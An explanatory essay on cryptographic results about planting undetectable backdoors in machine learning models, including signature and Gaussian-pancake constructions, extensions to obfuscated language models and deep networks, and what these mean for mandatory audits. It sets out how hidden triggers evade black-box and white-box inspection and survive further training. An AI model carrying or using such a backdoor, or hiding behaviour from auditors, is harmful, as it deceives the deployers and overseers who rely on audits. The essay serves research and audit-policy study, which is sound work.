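# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and the case for and against mandatory audits

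## Models trained by others, backdoors, and what an auditor can see

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who holds a secret change the model's output by altering its input. Researchers had planted and searched for backdoors for some years, largely by trial and error, before cryptographers studied them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of model, whoever trains the model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model will find. Their proofs rely on the same sort of assumptions as modern encryption. The result matters for policy because many plans for governing AI rely on independent auditors to examine models, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues pointed out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

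### Why people use models they did not train

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called weights. A training algorithm typically starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Training takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* treats these as two separate reasons to outsource it. A company with no machine learning staff hands over its data, gets a model back and can do little except try it out. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computers can specify the network's design and the training procedure, and can inspect the weights when they arrive.

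Many organisations use a model that somebody else has already trained, either as it is or after training it a little further on their own data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that as organisations do this more, they become more exposed to malicious functions that someone has inserted upstream.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside provider, which they call Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. When the model arrives, the bank tests it on applications it kept out of the training data and counts the mistakes. Snoogle can hardly cheat on this check, since a classifier with any noticeable error rate would make mistakes on the sample too.

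But testing the classifier on a sample of ordinary applications shows only how it handles ordinary applications. Suppose Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. A customer who wants $20,000 might have to ask for $20,013. Snoogle can then sell what the paper calls a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each paying customer which digits to change. The bank lends money to people it meant to refuse, even though its accuracy figures stay as good as they were at delivery.

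### Backdoor, key and trigger

In the bank's case, the backdoor is the mechanism inside the classifier. The trigger is the altered input, or the alteration itself. The backdoor key is the secret Snoogle needs to work out the right alteration for a given customer.

The formal definition has the same parts. Write the two possible outputs as −1 and 1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, does the training: it takes the data and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a key *bk*. The second, Activate, takes an input *x* and the key and returns a new input *x′*, such that

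‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ and *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The first condition limits the size of the change to γ, and the second requires the output to flip. Making the backdoor hard to find takes a further requirement, undetectability, which compares *h̃* with the classifiers that a specified honest training method would have produced.

Older backdoors were cruder. In an example from NIST, an attacker trains an image classifier to give any picture containing a square of white pixels the label the attacker wants. The square, or trigger, is the only secret, so anyone who notices it can copy it. A key, by contrast, can yield a different trigger for each input. In either case, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model would misbehave often enough to make users suspicious, as NIST notes in its entry on "trojans" (another word for backdoors).

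A backdoor also differs from an ordinary error or a bias in its rarity, and it need not leave any trace in the statistics of ordinary use. An ordinary error is a mistake nobody planned, and the bank's accuracy test estimates how often such mistakes occur. A bias is a systematic tendency, such as refusing applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. It shows up on ordinary inputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them and compares the right groups has a fair chance of seeing it, though Casper and colleagues caution that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

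Adversarial examples are harder to tell apart from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Honestly trained classifiers are full of such weak spots, and an input altered with a backdoor key is, taken by itself, an adversarial example too. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless list four differences:

- Anyone with enough skill can look for natural adversarial examples and exploit them. Planted ones require the key.
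- A trainer can plant a backdoor even where the honest training method would have guaranteed a model with no adversarial examples at all.
- Proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm does not settle the matter, because the trainer may have tampered with the random numbers that went into it.
- The change can be much smaller. For an input with *d* entries, natural adversarial examples need a change of size about √*d*, while the planted ones need about *d*^ε for some small ε. With a million entries and ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, that is about 4 against 1,000.

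The second difference matters most for the bank. After testing accuracy, the bank would naturally test robustness next by searching for small input changes that flip the output. If it found none, it would have some reassurance about natural weak spots, but it still wouldn't know whether Snoogle had added one.

### Audits, certificates and kinds of access

An audit is an examination of a developer's model, practices or claims by an independent party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a claim is true.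 An auditor might verify the claims "this classifier is 94 per cent accurate" and "we trained this classifier only on the data you gave us", but most of the evidence for the second is outside the classifier.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) sorts audits by what the auditor examines: the AI system itself, the design of its training, the plans for deploying it, the security of the organisation and its systems, or the institutions that govern all of these. Only the first kind mainly examines a model. If the bank sent auditors to Snoogle's offices to find out who could alter the training code, they could complete that security audit without running the classifier.

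Certification is a formal statement that a model or a developer meets a stated requirement. Its value depends on the requirement and on the examination behind it. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to stay valid only while their underlying assumptions hold, since an AI system can change within days of an assessment. They also borrow the idea of an "expectations gap" from financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees, for example, the absence of fraud, although the auditor's mandate is narrower. To make this gap visible, they propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they can rule out materially significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A developer that plants a backdoor in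 its own model and then submits the model for audit is committing this kind of deception.

What an auditor can find depends on what the auditor may see. Casper and colleagues distinguish these kinds of access:

- **Black-box access.** The auditor submits inputs and reads outputs. The bank types in applications and sees what comes back.
- **White-box access.** The auditor has the full model, including the weights and the intermediate values it computes, and can train it further to see what emerges. The bank opens the file.
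- **Outside-the-box access.** The auditor sees how the developer made the model and means to use it: source code, training data, documentation, records of design choices, results of internal tests. The bank reads Snoogle's files.

Grey-box access covers the many degrees between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor gets some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale. An auditor can have every weight of a model and know nothing about where its training data came from, or can read the whole training record without having access to the model. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to examine the data and the methodology, even with full white-box access.

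Black-box access, which lets an auditor only query a model, is the weakest kind. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system in general. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot show that there are none, and backdoors are among the failures they can miss. Third-party evaluations still typically had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

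In the security literature, including NIST's taxonomy, "white-box" and "black-box" usually describe what an attacker knows. Goldwasser and colleagues use them to describe what the person looking for the backdoor may inspect, which is the sense that matters for audits. Their white-box results are somewhat stronger than the label suggests, because that person also gets the training data, which Casper and colleagues would count as outside-the-box material.

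### What cryptographers mean by "cannot"

When cryptographers say that nobody can find a backdoor, they mean that if some *hardness assumption* is true, every *efficient* algorithm will fail to find it, except with *negligible* probability. Someone with unlimited time could still find it by trying everything.

A toy backdoor from the 2022 paper illustrates the first two ideas. Snoogle divides the entries of the input into *n* groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which determines whether its count of non-negative entries must be odd or even. The backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. Each group does so by chance with probability one half, so a given input activates the backdoor by accident with probability 2^−*n*. Someone who knows the secret bits can make any input activate it by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group.

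With *n* = 10 the backdoor is badly hidden, because each application has a 1 in 1,024 chance of setting it off. A bank that tested 5,000 applications should expect to do so about five times. With *n* = 128, a tester who had tried a trillion applications every second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a billion of setting it off even once. Snoogle's own work grows only from at most 10 sign changes to at most 128. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* estimates that 2^50 steps on an ordinary computer cost about as much as a cup of coffee, and that 2^128 steps would take the effort of a billion human civilisations.

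An **efficient algorithm** is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 128, *n*³ is about two million steps, which a laptop can do in an instant. Trying all 2^*n* combinations is not efficient. A **negligible probability** is one that, as *n* grows, eventually falls below 1/*n*, below 1/*n*², and below the inverse of every other fixed power of *n*. An efficient tester can repeat a test only so many times, and negligible chances added over that many repetitions are still negligible. Both definitions concern what happens as *n* grows. An algorithm that takes *n*^100 steps therefore counts as efficient but is useless in practice, and when a guarantee holds for large enough *n*, somebody has to estimate separately whether 128 is large enough for a real system.

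The toy backdoor hides only from black-box testers. Anyone who reads the network can see the extra machinery. To hide from a reader of the weights, the whole model has to look like one from honest training, and **computational indistinguishability** makes "look like" precise. Imagine that someone tosses a coin in secret, gives the auditor an honestly trained model on heads and a backdoored one on tails, and asks which it is. The two kinds are indistinguishable if no efficient auditor does better than guessing by more than a negligible margin. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm *A*,

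|Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1]| is negligible in *n*.

A backdoor would fail this demanding standard if an auditor were right 51 per cent of the time, however large *n* became. Quanta Magazine compares the problem to spotting a loaded die. The die's rolls are still random, but enough of them will usually reveal that it is loaded. Mathematicians can, however, construct pairs of random sources that differ in important ways but are extremely difficult to tell apart. If a trainer draws a model's random starting values from the wrong source in such a pair, an inspector who looks at the values will see nothing odd.

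Nobody knows for certain that such pairs exist. The claim rests on a **hardness assumption**, an unproven but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. The most general one is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Others concern particular problems that mathematicians have tried for years to solve efficiently, without success. The security proof works by reduction, showing how to turn any efficient detector of the backdoor into an efficient solution of the hard problem. If the assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable, and much of the encryption that banks use is also insecure.

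Goldwasser and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from their proofs, calling them "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". An opponent of compulsory audits could go further and argue that the law should not require auditors to look for what they provably cannot find. Whether that argument holds depends on which models the proofs cover and how much of an audit consists of searching the finished model.

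## What the 2022 theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main theorems about planting backdoors. The first shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor in any kind of classifier from an auditor who can only query the model. The second covers an auditor who reads every weight, but it applies only to two simple families of network whose first layer is random. Neither theorem shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor in every kind of model from every kind of inspection.

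### Undetectable compared with what

The definition starts from an honest training method, **Train**, an efficient algorithm that takes labelled examples from some data distribution and returns a classifier *h*. Train uses random numbers, for instance to choose the starting weights, so two runs on the same data can give different classifiers. An auditor therefore has to compare a suspect model with the range of models that Train might have produced, each with some probability, rather than with a single correct model.

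An adversarial trainer runs **Backdoor** in place of Train and gets a classifier *h̃* together with the backdoor key, which **Activate** later uses to alter inputs. The pair (Backdoor, Activate) is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution,

*h* ← Train and *h̃* ← Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable.

The requirement has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the auditor's access to the model. A third version, the weakest, limits the auditor to averages over the data, such as the error rate, which is all the bank learns from its accuracy test.

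The definition concerns only whether a model could pass for the output of one stated method, not whether it is clean in an absolute sense. A network with a strange extra component would stand out among the outputs of ordinary training, but it would look normal if the stated method always added that component.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this point to distinguish their work from an earlier result by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon. Those three showed how a trainer could produce a model that fits its training data perfectly and mislabels nearly everything else, yet still appears to work. But their model is an obfuscated program, one deliberately scrambled to hide how it works. Ordinary training algorithms don't output such programs, so the model isn't undetectable in the 2022 sense.

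The definition also requires Backdoor to match Train's accuracy, which keeps triggers rare in ordinary data. White-box undetectability is stricter and probably rules out the common technique of planting altered examples in the training data, because statistical tests can detect the traces they leave.

Before 2022, researchers used "undetectable" loosely. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, for example, built backdoors by hand and reported that these introduced no artifacts. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this claim was based on evading the defences that existed at the time, and that a later defence might have detected the backdoors. A proof of indistinguishability also covers future defences.

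### A backdoor that queries cannot find

The toy backdoor is visible in the network, and anyone who reads the network also learns the secret parity bits and can then use the backdoor. The black-box theorem avoids this second weakness by replacing the parity checks with a digital signature.

A digital signature scheme produces a secret signing key, which can sign any message, and a matching public verification key, which anyone can use to check the signature. An attacker without the signing key cannot efficiently forge a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of the attacker's choice. Cryptographers have known since 1990 how to build such schemes from any one-way function, so the theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist.

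To plant the backdoor, the trainer takes any finished classifier *h* and treats each input as having three parts: a main part *w*, a single bit *y*, and a stretch *σ* that is long enough to hold a signature. The new classifier is

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if *σ* is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

The model contains only the verification key. Snoogle keeps the signing key, which serves as the backdoor key. To activate the backdoor on a given input, Snoogle sets *y* to the output it wants and overwrites *σ* with the matching signature. For a signature of *n* bits, this changes at most *n* + 1 entries and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Snoogle needs no access to the training data.

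The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training method Train has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and also non-replicable, a property explained below. The backdoor is undetectable because *h* and *h̃* agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester who found a disagreement would have forged a signature. An efficient tester has only a negligible chance of doing that, so its queries to *h̃* will almost certainly return the same answers as queries to *h*.

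The same reasoning proves the stronger result that even someone with the complete description of *h̃* cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from *h*. If the bank inspected Snoogle's classifier and found the verification mechanism, it would know about the backdoor but still be unable to trigger it.

This theorem applies only if the input has room for a signature. Two digits of a loan amount are too few, because they allow only a hundred combinations and the bank could quickly try them all. The $20,013 application illustrates what a backdoor does, but the theorem would not protect a backdoor that small. A scanned document or a photograph has plenty of room, because a signature needs only one bit in each of several hundred pixels.

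### Why seeing triggers does not help

Suppose the bank catches ten of Snoogle's customers and obtains the original and altered versions of each application. If the backdoor is non-replicable, those ten pairs do not help anyone produce an eleventh.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model, but Alice may also submit inputs of her choice to Activate and receive the altered versions. Each tries to produce a new pair of inputs that are close together but get different outputs, and Alice may not reuse an altered input she received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy Alice could use, Bob has one that succeeds almost as often.

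The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers have natural adversarial examples that Bob might find by himself, and no backdoor design can prevent that.

The proof shows how Bob can do without Activate. He generates his own signing and verification keys and puts the verification key into his copy of the model. He can then produce any signature Alice's strategy needs, so he runs that strategy on his copy. Any new pair it finds cannot depend on a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore be an ordinary weak spot of the underlying classifier, so it also works on the original model. Alice's extra access gave her no advantage over Bob.

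For Snoogle, this means that customers cannot set up a rival profile-cleaning business. It also hinders defenders trying to reverse-engineer the backdoor from captured triggers. A captured trigger can still serve as evidence, because an auditor who also has the weights can run the verification step and confirm that the signature is valid, which would be very hard to explain innocently.

### What a reader of the code might notice

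The signature backdoor adds a verification procedure that runs alongside the original classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it from someone who reads the model. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) write in *Backdoors in ML Models* that the construction is not white-box undetectable, because anyone with the weights could inspect the embedded circuit. Their text is a set of lecture notes from an MIT course taught by Vaikuntanathan, who also co-wrote the 2022 work.

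Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme whose verification circuit fits into a four-layer network, so adding it to a classifier with four or more layers does not make the classifier deeper. They think it plausible that a trainer could conceal the circuit well in some cases, but they do not prove it. The theorem does not establish how likely an auditor would be to spot the circuit among billions of weights.

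According to Goldwasser and colleagues, even indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program obfuscation, is too weak to make a backdoor white-box undetectable. It makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. But an obfuscated program may conceal its purpose and still look nothing like a network produced by ordinary training. In 2022 they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Later papers have extended their results.

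### A backdoor that survives full inspection

For white-box undetectability, the backdoored weights themselves have to look like those of an honestly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a faster substitute for kernel methods, a family of statistical techniques.

The honest method builds a network with one hidden layer in two steps. It first draws *m* random vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, along with a random shift *b*ᵢ for each. These define the features

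φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The method then learns output weights *w*ᵢ from the data and classifies *x* by the sign of Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*). Only the output weights depend on the data. The first layer is random and stays as it was drawn.

The backdoored version draws the vectors *g*ᵢ from a different distribution, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Its samples resemble ordinary Gaussian samples, except that they lie on thin parallel slices perpendicular to a secret direction. The trainer arranges the slices so that, for every vector in the first layer, the inner product with the backdoor key *bk*, written ⟨*g*ᵢ, *bk*⟩, is extremely close to a half-integer such as 3½ or −7½.

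To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds *bk* to the input. Inside each cosine, this adds 2π times a half-integer, which is an odd multiple of π. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign, so

φᵢ(*x* + *bk*) ≈ −φᵢ(*x*)

for every feature at once. The weighted sum changes sign too, and the classification flips. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present a variant that uses whole numbers instead of half-integers. There, adding the secret leaves every feature unchanged, and the trainer gets pairs of very different inputs that the model cannot tell apart.

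The flip is approximate because the products are only close to half-integers. An input whose weighted sum was almost zero might therefore end up on the wrong side. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the trained output layer leaves a small margin around each valid input. The guarantee covers only inputs that have this margin.

### Why the weights give nothing away

The proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a Gaussian vector and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. Either every *z* is purely random, or it follows a hidden rule,

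*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *s* is a secret direction, γ a scaling factor and *e* a little noise. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to determine which case holds. Keeping only those vectors *y* whose *z* is close to ½ gives the pancakes that the backdoor needs.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that CLWE is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem. The hardness is also "worst-case", meaning that an efficient method for detecting randomly generated pancakes would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that solves the lattice problem for every lattice, even the hardest.

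The undetectability proof is then short. Suppose an auditor had an efficient detector for backdoored Fourier-feature networks. The auditor could take a batch of vectors drawn from either the Gaussian or the pancake distribution, use them as a first layer, train the output weights on any data, and run the detector on the resulting network. The result would identify the vectors' distribution, which the assumption rules out. The argument works for any data distribution and any efficient way of training the output layer that leaves the required margin, including methods meant to produce robust classifiers.

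The adversarial trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Snoogle can use the bank's data and the prescribed network and run the prescribed algorithm faithfully. If it hands over the random numbers afterwards, they will pass every efficient test. A proof that Snoogle carried out the computation correctly would therefore also have to cover the source of its randomness, and Goldwasser and colleagues include this requirement in their proposals for verified training. They mention a precedent from cryptography, the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had standardised.

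Spectral tests, among the better-known methods of looking for backdoors, search a collection of vectors for a direction in which the vectors vary suspiciously. They have little to find with pancakes because the slices can be very close together. In 500 dimensions, the gap can be about 1/45 of a standard deviation, so the overall spread along the secret direction is practically the same as in any other. The slices are visible only along almost exactly the secret direction.

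A cleverer spectral test would not help, because any efficient test that worked would also solve CLWE. Goldwasser and colleagues add that even before anyone had proved CLWE hard, researchers had found evidence that spectral and related methods fail on very similar problems.

This backdoor is easy to replicate, which is a serious drawback for its owner. The change is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains one application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key. Snoogle's first customer could then sell altered applications without Snoogle. An auditor with the same pair could multiply the key by the first-layer vectors, find that the results are all half-integers, and prove that someone had planted a backdoor. The theorem therefore keeps the backdoor secret only from people who have not seen it in use. Later work found another weakness in the Fourier-features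 construction.

### The version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a second white-box construction, which they call preliminary, for networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The honest method draws the first layer at random, averages the ReLU outputs, and answers yes if the average exceeds a threshold. It learns only the threshold from the data.

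In the backdoored version, the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few entries of the input. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the numbers that enter the ReLUs. The ReLUs turn negative numbers into zero, so their average output rises and crosses the threshold. This backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

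This backdoor's concealment depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of finding a faint extra variation that involves only a few unknown entries. A spectral test looks for extra variation, but variation this faint can disappear among the chance fluctuations in all the other directions. The hardness of sparse PCA rests in turn on the planted clique conjecture, which can be described using a large crowd in which any two people know each other with probability one half. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether a modest group whose members all know one another has been hidden in the crowd.

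The ReLU result is weaker than the Fourier-features result in other ways too. The argument that the backdoor activates is only a sketch. Making the backdoor's trace in the weights fainter also requires a larger change to the input. Inputs have length 1, and the change must be longer than 1/θ, where θ measures the extra variance in the weights. If θ is 1 or less, the change is longer than the input.

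### How small the planted changes are

The claim that natural adversarial examples need a change of about √*d* comes from a general fact about high-dimensional spaces. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues derive it from an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand. Take inputs made of *d* random bits and a classifier that is wrong on a fraction μ of them. The share of inputs within *b* bit-flips of a mistake is then at least

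1 − e^(−*b*²/*d*) / μ.

If inputs are a million bits long and a model misclassifies 1 per cent of all inputs, then for 99 per cent of inputs, flipping about 3,000 bits (0.3 per cent) is enough to reach one that the model misclassifies.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that the argument covers almost all inputs and assumes that the entries of an input are independent of one another, which the pixels of a photograph are not. A signature backdoor has neither limitation, since its owner can alter any input. The size of the alteration depends on the length of the signature and barely on the size of the input. A 500-bit signature changes at most 501 entries, whether the image has a million pixels or a billion.

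Under the theorem, the Fourier-features backdoor needs changes to only about *d*^ε of the *d* entries, for any ε above zero. With a million entries and ε = 0.1, that is about four entries, which is too few for a workable design. The construction hides a smaller pancake distribution in a secret subset of the entries, and the lattice problem behind it has as many dimensions as that subset has entries. Finding short vectors in a four-dimensional lattice is easy, so the proof would not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

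If real security requires 500 dimensions, the change affects 500 of the million entries, which is still fewer than 3,000 but no longer a negligible fraction of it. The input would need about 10^27 entries for *d*^0.1 to reach 500. The theorem correctly describes what happens as *d* grows, but the advantage at realistic sizes is real but much smaller than the exponents suggest.

### What further training does to a backdoor

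A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor might try to damage it by training the model a little more. The standard method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training by gradient descent. The buyer's training data contains no valid signatures, because producing one would require a forgery. The verification part of the network therefore stays inactive on all of that data. Slightly changing its weights does not affect the loss, so gradient descent updates the rest of the network but not those weights.

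They also prove a broader theorem, that any neural network *N* of depth *d* can be converted into a network *N′* of similar size and depth *d* + 1 that gives the same output on every input and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss. The proof places three copies of *N* side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight in the copies affects at most one vote, so the result stays the same. A small change to the voting unit has no effect either. Every derivative is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

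The broader theorem is less alarming than it may sound. Anyone who reads the network would notice that it consists of three copies with a vote at the end, and an owner who tried to update it would soon notice that it had stopped learning. The theorem also covers only gradient descent, so it does not guarantee that the backdoor survives if someone retrains the model from scratch or changes many weights at once. The signature backdoor is more troubling because the rest of the model keeps learning normally.

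Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors survive further training. This is a large gap, since developers usually start a neural network from random weights and then train all of its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the white-box construction a proof of concept.

### What follows for certifying robustness

A robustness certifier is an algorithm that checks whether a classifier is robust, meaning free of adversarial examples. A certifier is *complete* if it approves every robust classifier, and *sound* if it rejects every one that is not. Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors rule out efficient certifiers that are both.

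Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an adversarial trainer can backdoor it undetectably. The honest classifier *h* has no adversarial examples, while every input to the backdoored classifier *h̃* has one. A complete and sound certifier would approve *h* and reject *h̃*, distinguishing the two and contradicting undetectability.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that this reasoning extends to every possible robust learning method. They are right about certifiers that only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with every training method. For certifiers that read the weights, the reasoning requires a white-box undetectable backdoor in the particular training method, and the 2022 constructions provide one only for networks with random features. Someone could still design a robust training method and a certifier that reads the model's weights, provided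 that nobody can plant such a backdoor in that method.

Allowing a certifier to be incomplete does not help where such a backdoor exists. To be sound, it must reject the backdoored models, and because it can't tell them from honest ones, it must reject nearly all honest models too. It is still possible to make a model safer without certifying it as delivered, for instance by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of each input, a method Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse.

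### The results side by side

| Result | Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Black-box | Any classifier whose inputs can hold a signature | One-way functions exist | That a reader of the weights would miss the added circuit |
| Fourier-features backdoor | White-box, plus the training data and random numbers | Cosine networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer | Lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers | Non-replicability, or survival if someone trains the first layer |
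| Random ReLU backdoor | White-box, plus the training data and random numbers | ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random weights and a learned threshold | Planted clique conjecture, by way of sparse PCA | Flips in both directions, or a change that is small relative to the input |
| Persistence under gradient descent | Not applicable, since the theorem does not concern detection | Any neural network, after conversion into three copies and a vote | None | Concealment from a reader, or resistance to other ways of changing the weights |
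| No efficient certifier of robustness that is both complete and sound | Black-box for every robust training method; white-box only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists | Classifiers from robust training methods | The assumption behind the backdoor in question | That certification by reading the weights fails for every training method |

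## How far the theorems reach the models that are audited

A large language model has many layers, and its developer trains all of them. The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only networks with a single, untrained hidden layer, whereas the signature backdoor can be added to any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. The gap between the theorems and the audited models therefore concerns auditors who can read the weights. Since 2024, researchers have extended the white-box proofs to deeper networks, language models and common types of image classifier, but every proof so far requires something that ordinary training does not provide.

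### Models that everyone obfuscates

Goldwasser and colleagues had thought program obfuscation was not enough to hide a backdoor from someone reading the weights, because a scrambled program may look nothing like an ordinary network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by changing what counts as an honest model. Its honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network for release. The developer might do this to protect trade secrets or to prevent people from extracting training data from the weights. A backdoored model then no longer stands out, because every honest model also contains obfuscated circuits.

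If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, any training method followed by an obfuscation step provably has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. None of the 2022 constructions had both properties.

The constructions by Kalavasis and colleagues depend on obfuscating the model. They call these constructions "purely theoretical", and other cryptographers consider the obfuscation technique far too inefficient to use. An auditor would also see immediately that the model was obfuscated and could ask for the network as it was before obfuscation. The theorem does not cover an auditor who gets that earlier version.

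Extending the theorems to language models requires another assumption, because a sentence lacks the low-order digits in which a trigger can hide in a loan application or a photograph. Kalavasis and colleagues assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. Given that function, they show how to plant an undetectable backdoor in an obfuscated language model.

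### Deep networks with a frozen random layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for deep networks that does without obfuscation. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by a random Gaussian matrix and passes on a much shorter list of *m* numbers. Training never changes this matrix.
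- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they keep close points close and distant points distant, within fixed factors. Training may otherwise change them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each condition has some precedent. Random matrices of this kind shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points, and some researchers deliberately limit how far a network can stretch distances to make it more robust. Digital data is already discrete. A developer might reasonably build a network that meets all three conditions, but developers normally train the first layer along with the rest.

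The backdoor itself works in the opposite direction from Snoogle's, which turns a small change of input into a large change of output. Here the key *z* is a list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and adding it changes every entry of the input while the output hardly moves. The trainer has arranged for the first-layer matrix *A* to send *z* almost to zero, so that

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*,

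and the later layers receive nearly the same numbers as before. The owner can thus give any input a distant partner that the model treats as almost identical. This would not directly help Snoogle's customers, who want a different answer to nearly the same application. It would help someone who wanted a matching system to confuse two different images, and Bogdanov and colleagues mention false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems.

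They measure how well the backdoor hides by total variation distance, the largest difference that any test can show between the honest and the backdoored model, however much computing power it uses. The theorem bounds this distance by

Õ(√(*m*/*n*)),

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. Concealment here needs no hardness assumption, which is why the title calls the backdoor *statistically* undetectable. Honest random matrices of this shape nearly always have such vectors *z* too, although nobody knows how to find them efficiently. If an auditor with unlimited time found one, it would prove nothing about the trainer.

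The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only like a fixed power of *n*. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test, adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights, that comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component along *z*, so it has effectively lost one of its *n* directions, which lowers the total by about *m* on average. With a million inputs and *m* = 1,000, the total for a model without a backdoor averages a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000, and the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000. An auditor who judged one model this way would be right only slightly more than half the time. By the same arithmetic, the shortfall would reach three standard deviations if the auditor could pool about 18,000 models, each with its own planted secret, whereas no feasible number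 of models would be enough if the distance were negligible.

The demonstration in the paper is far from those proportions. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 numbers to 256. √(*m*/*n*) is therefore about 0.57, and the bound guarantees very little. They leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work. The network was still reasonably useful, since a simple classifier using its outputs was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models.

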